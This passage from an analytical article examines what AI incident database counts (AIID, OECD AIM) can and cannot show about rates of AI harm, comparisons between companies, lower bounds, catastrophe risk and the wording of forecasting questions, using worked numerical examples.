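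Only one comparison uses the same company and automated counts on both sides, and it shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement, but the gap between this figure and the 80% figure suggests that much of the headline decline comes from comparing slow human record-keeping with fast automated counts.

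The index supports the conclusion that publicly visible incidents grew more slowly than use. It is still uncertain whether harm per use fell, though Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm suggest that it probably did for some harms. The incident index almost quadrupled, so it doesn't show that total harm fell. An insurer would also need to know the size of losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst cases are becoming more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

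### Claims that AI harm is rising

The counts show that the public record of AI harm is growing quickly. To judge whether harm itself is growing, an analyst can calculate how much reporting would have to change to explain the growth in the record. AIID's total rose 2.25-fold from 2022 to 2024, according to figures in TIME. Harm increased over that period if the combined effect of reporting probability and duplicates rose by less than a factor of 2.25, and fell if it rose by more.

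Nobody has measured that factor for AIID as a whole, and few harms besides driverless car crashes have mandatory reports to check it against. Total harm has probably still risen, because the use of AI has grown so much that the harm rate would have needed to fall very steeply to offset it. But that argument rests on the usage figures, not on AIID's counts.

The counts offer almost no support for the claim that the harm rate is rising. The best-measured cases suggest that it is falling, at least for crashes per mile.

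### Comparing companies

Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present AIID's counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and clearly explain the coverage bias.

Suppose AIID lists 60 chatbot incidents for a company with 600 million users and 15 for a company with 50 million users.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 60 | 15 |
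| Users | 600 million | 50 million |
| Incidents per million users | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Incidents per million users, if journalists are three times as likely to report the larger company's failures | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The last row divides the larger company's count by three to adjust for heavier coverage by journalists. The larger company has four times as many incidents as its rival but only a third as many per user, or a ninth after the adjustment. If each of the smaller company's users spends ten times as long in conversation, however, the two companies have about the same adjusted rate per hour, and the smaller one looks safer without the adjustment.

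A fair comparison of companies needs the same harm, the same unit of exposure and the same duty to report. California's collision records come fairly close to this, because every company testing there follows the same reporting rule and also reports its mileage. AIID's records are more useful for learning what went wrong at each company than for ranking the companies.

### Naming the most common harm

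Deepfakes account for about a quarter of AIID's incidents in Abraham and colleagues' data, and autonomous vehicles for about 6%. Deepfake harms are likely to be much more than four times as common as harms from autonomous vehicles, because journalists are more likely to miss a deepfake than a robotaxi crash that blocks a street. Biased credit or hiring decisions rarely reach the news, so they can't be ranked from these counts.

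The ranking also depends on how broadly the categories are defined. "Deepfakes" can include investment fraud, sexual images and election videos. Splitting that category into three could put another harm at the top without changing any records.

Reporting can also change within a category. Abraham and colleagues note that before 2023 most misuse of deepfakes was scattered across underground forums and got little mainstream coverage. Deepfakes may therefore have been a common harm for some time before many cases were recorded. A survey that asks the same people about several harms would give a much better ranking, at least for harms that victims can recognise.

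### When the count isn't a lower bound

Incident databases miss so much that people often treat their totals as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues do so in their method, on the grounds that the true harm can't be smaller than what is already on record. This holds only if every record is genuine, separate and in the right category. If *H* is the true number of harms, *p* the reporting probability, *r* the records per recorded incident and *F* the number of false records, then the count is:

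*count = r × p × H + F*

It is a lower bound as long as this is no larger than *H*. For a common harm with little reporting, that is almost guaranteed. For a narrow category with good coverage it can easily fail:

| | Unfair credit decisions | Deaths in one kind of AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 10,000 | 20 |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 60% |
| Records per recorded incident | 1.5 | 1.5 |
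| Genuine records, with duplicates | 150 | 18 |
| False records | 15 | 15 |
| Count | 165 | 33 |

With the same duplication rate and the same number of false records, the first count is far below the truth and the second is 65% above it. Overcounting becomes more likely as reporting improves, because a database that already contains nearly every case has few missing harms to offset its duplicates and false records.

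AIM's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 came down to three individual cases after cleaning. There were probably far more cases than either number, so even 77 may be too low, but that conclusion comes from other evidence and not from the duplicate entries.

A list that someone has checked record by record gives a much safer minimum count than a raw total. If the records contain only allegations, the count is a minimum for documented allegations.

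### Small incidents as a warning of catastrophe

Abraham and colleagues suggest that less severe incidents may precede every serious one, and that responding to fast-growing types of incident could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is reasonable where the less severe and serious incidents share a mechanism. For example, if a robotaxi fails to detect a cyclist, who swerves away in time, the same failure could kill the next cyclist. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses for this reason, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

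A rising yearly count of AI incidents doesn't necessarily mean that a catastrophe is more likely, because the count rises in the same way whether the added incidents are dangerous near misses or court filings with invented citations. Another thousand such filings would be almost no evidence about the chance that an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon.

The totals are also too small to estimate the chance of such a rare event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the MIT AI Incident Tracker listed 1,366 AIID incidents in March 2026. Suppose none of them killed more than 1,000 people. By a standard rule of thumb, if an outcome hasn't occurred in *n* independent cases, its true share is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.22%. At 360 new incidents a year, that would allow for anywhere from zero to about eight such catastrophes in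 ten years. The records can't narrow that range, and the calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones.

Severity ratings don't yet help much. Abraham and colleagues tried weighting the 75 vehicle incidents by severity, but the rating they used was for national-security impact, not physical harm. It classed 33 incidents as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, even though the data include fatal crashes, such as the one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

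Some catastrophes might not be preceded by smaller incidents in the database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. It recommends that insurers develop catastrophe scenarios that trace these shared dependencies. Incident records can suggest scenarios and show which safeguards have already failed, but a count of separate small losses can't be used to estimate how many could happen at once.

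### Writing a question about a database total

Forecasting the total itself is legitimate, and anyone can score the forecast later. The question needs careful wording, though, because "How many AI incidents will there be in 2027?" has several correct answers. Suppose AIID's editors create 420 incident records during 2027, of which 340 have an incident date in that year. By July 2028, they have added 70 more incidents from 2027 after late reports and removed ten by merging records. The answer could be 420, 340 or 400.

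A good question settles the following points in advance:

| Point to settle | A workable rule for AIID |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Use the first weekly copy published on or after 1 July 2028 |
| Date field | Count by incident date, from 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Inclusion | Count incident records only, without issues or variants, whatever the type of harm |
| Merges | Count each surviving record once, under its own date, and ignore retired numbers |
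| Changes of method | Follow the editors' rules as they stand in the snapshot, or cancel the question if AIID changes its definition of an incident |

The source of the copy also matters. The MIT tracker's March 2026 figures included 5,499 reports, about 200 more than Abraham and colleagues' copy had five months earlier. By May, McGregor counted 6,173. It seems more likely that the tracker lagged behind the live database than that editors added nearly 700 reports in two months. A forecaster could have predicted AIID's growth correctly and still lost because the question used the tracker's count.

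At least one real question of this kind exists. In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked forecasters how many incidents and hazards the OECD would count in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. The question opened on 11 February and closed at the end of May. It specified the industry filter on AIM's chart and stated that hazards count, which removes two large sources of doubt.

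It left others open. The rules call for the May figure "once chart data for May 2026 are available", without naming a day, and AIM's past totals can change as the OECD reprocesses old entries. The question is also about how many incidents and hazards will "occur", but AIM dates its entries by news coverage, so a January accident first reported in March would count, but not a May accident first reported in July. A forecaster who understood this would have focused mainly on AIM's recent monthly totals for the sector, and less on whether medical AI was becoming safer.

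A safety forecast should be about an outcome with mandatory reports and known exposure. One example is how many Waymo driverless cars per million miles will be in crashes that set off an airbag during 2027. The question should also specify a date for the data, a rule for duplicate reports and a plan in case Waymo stops publishing its mileage.
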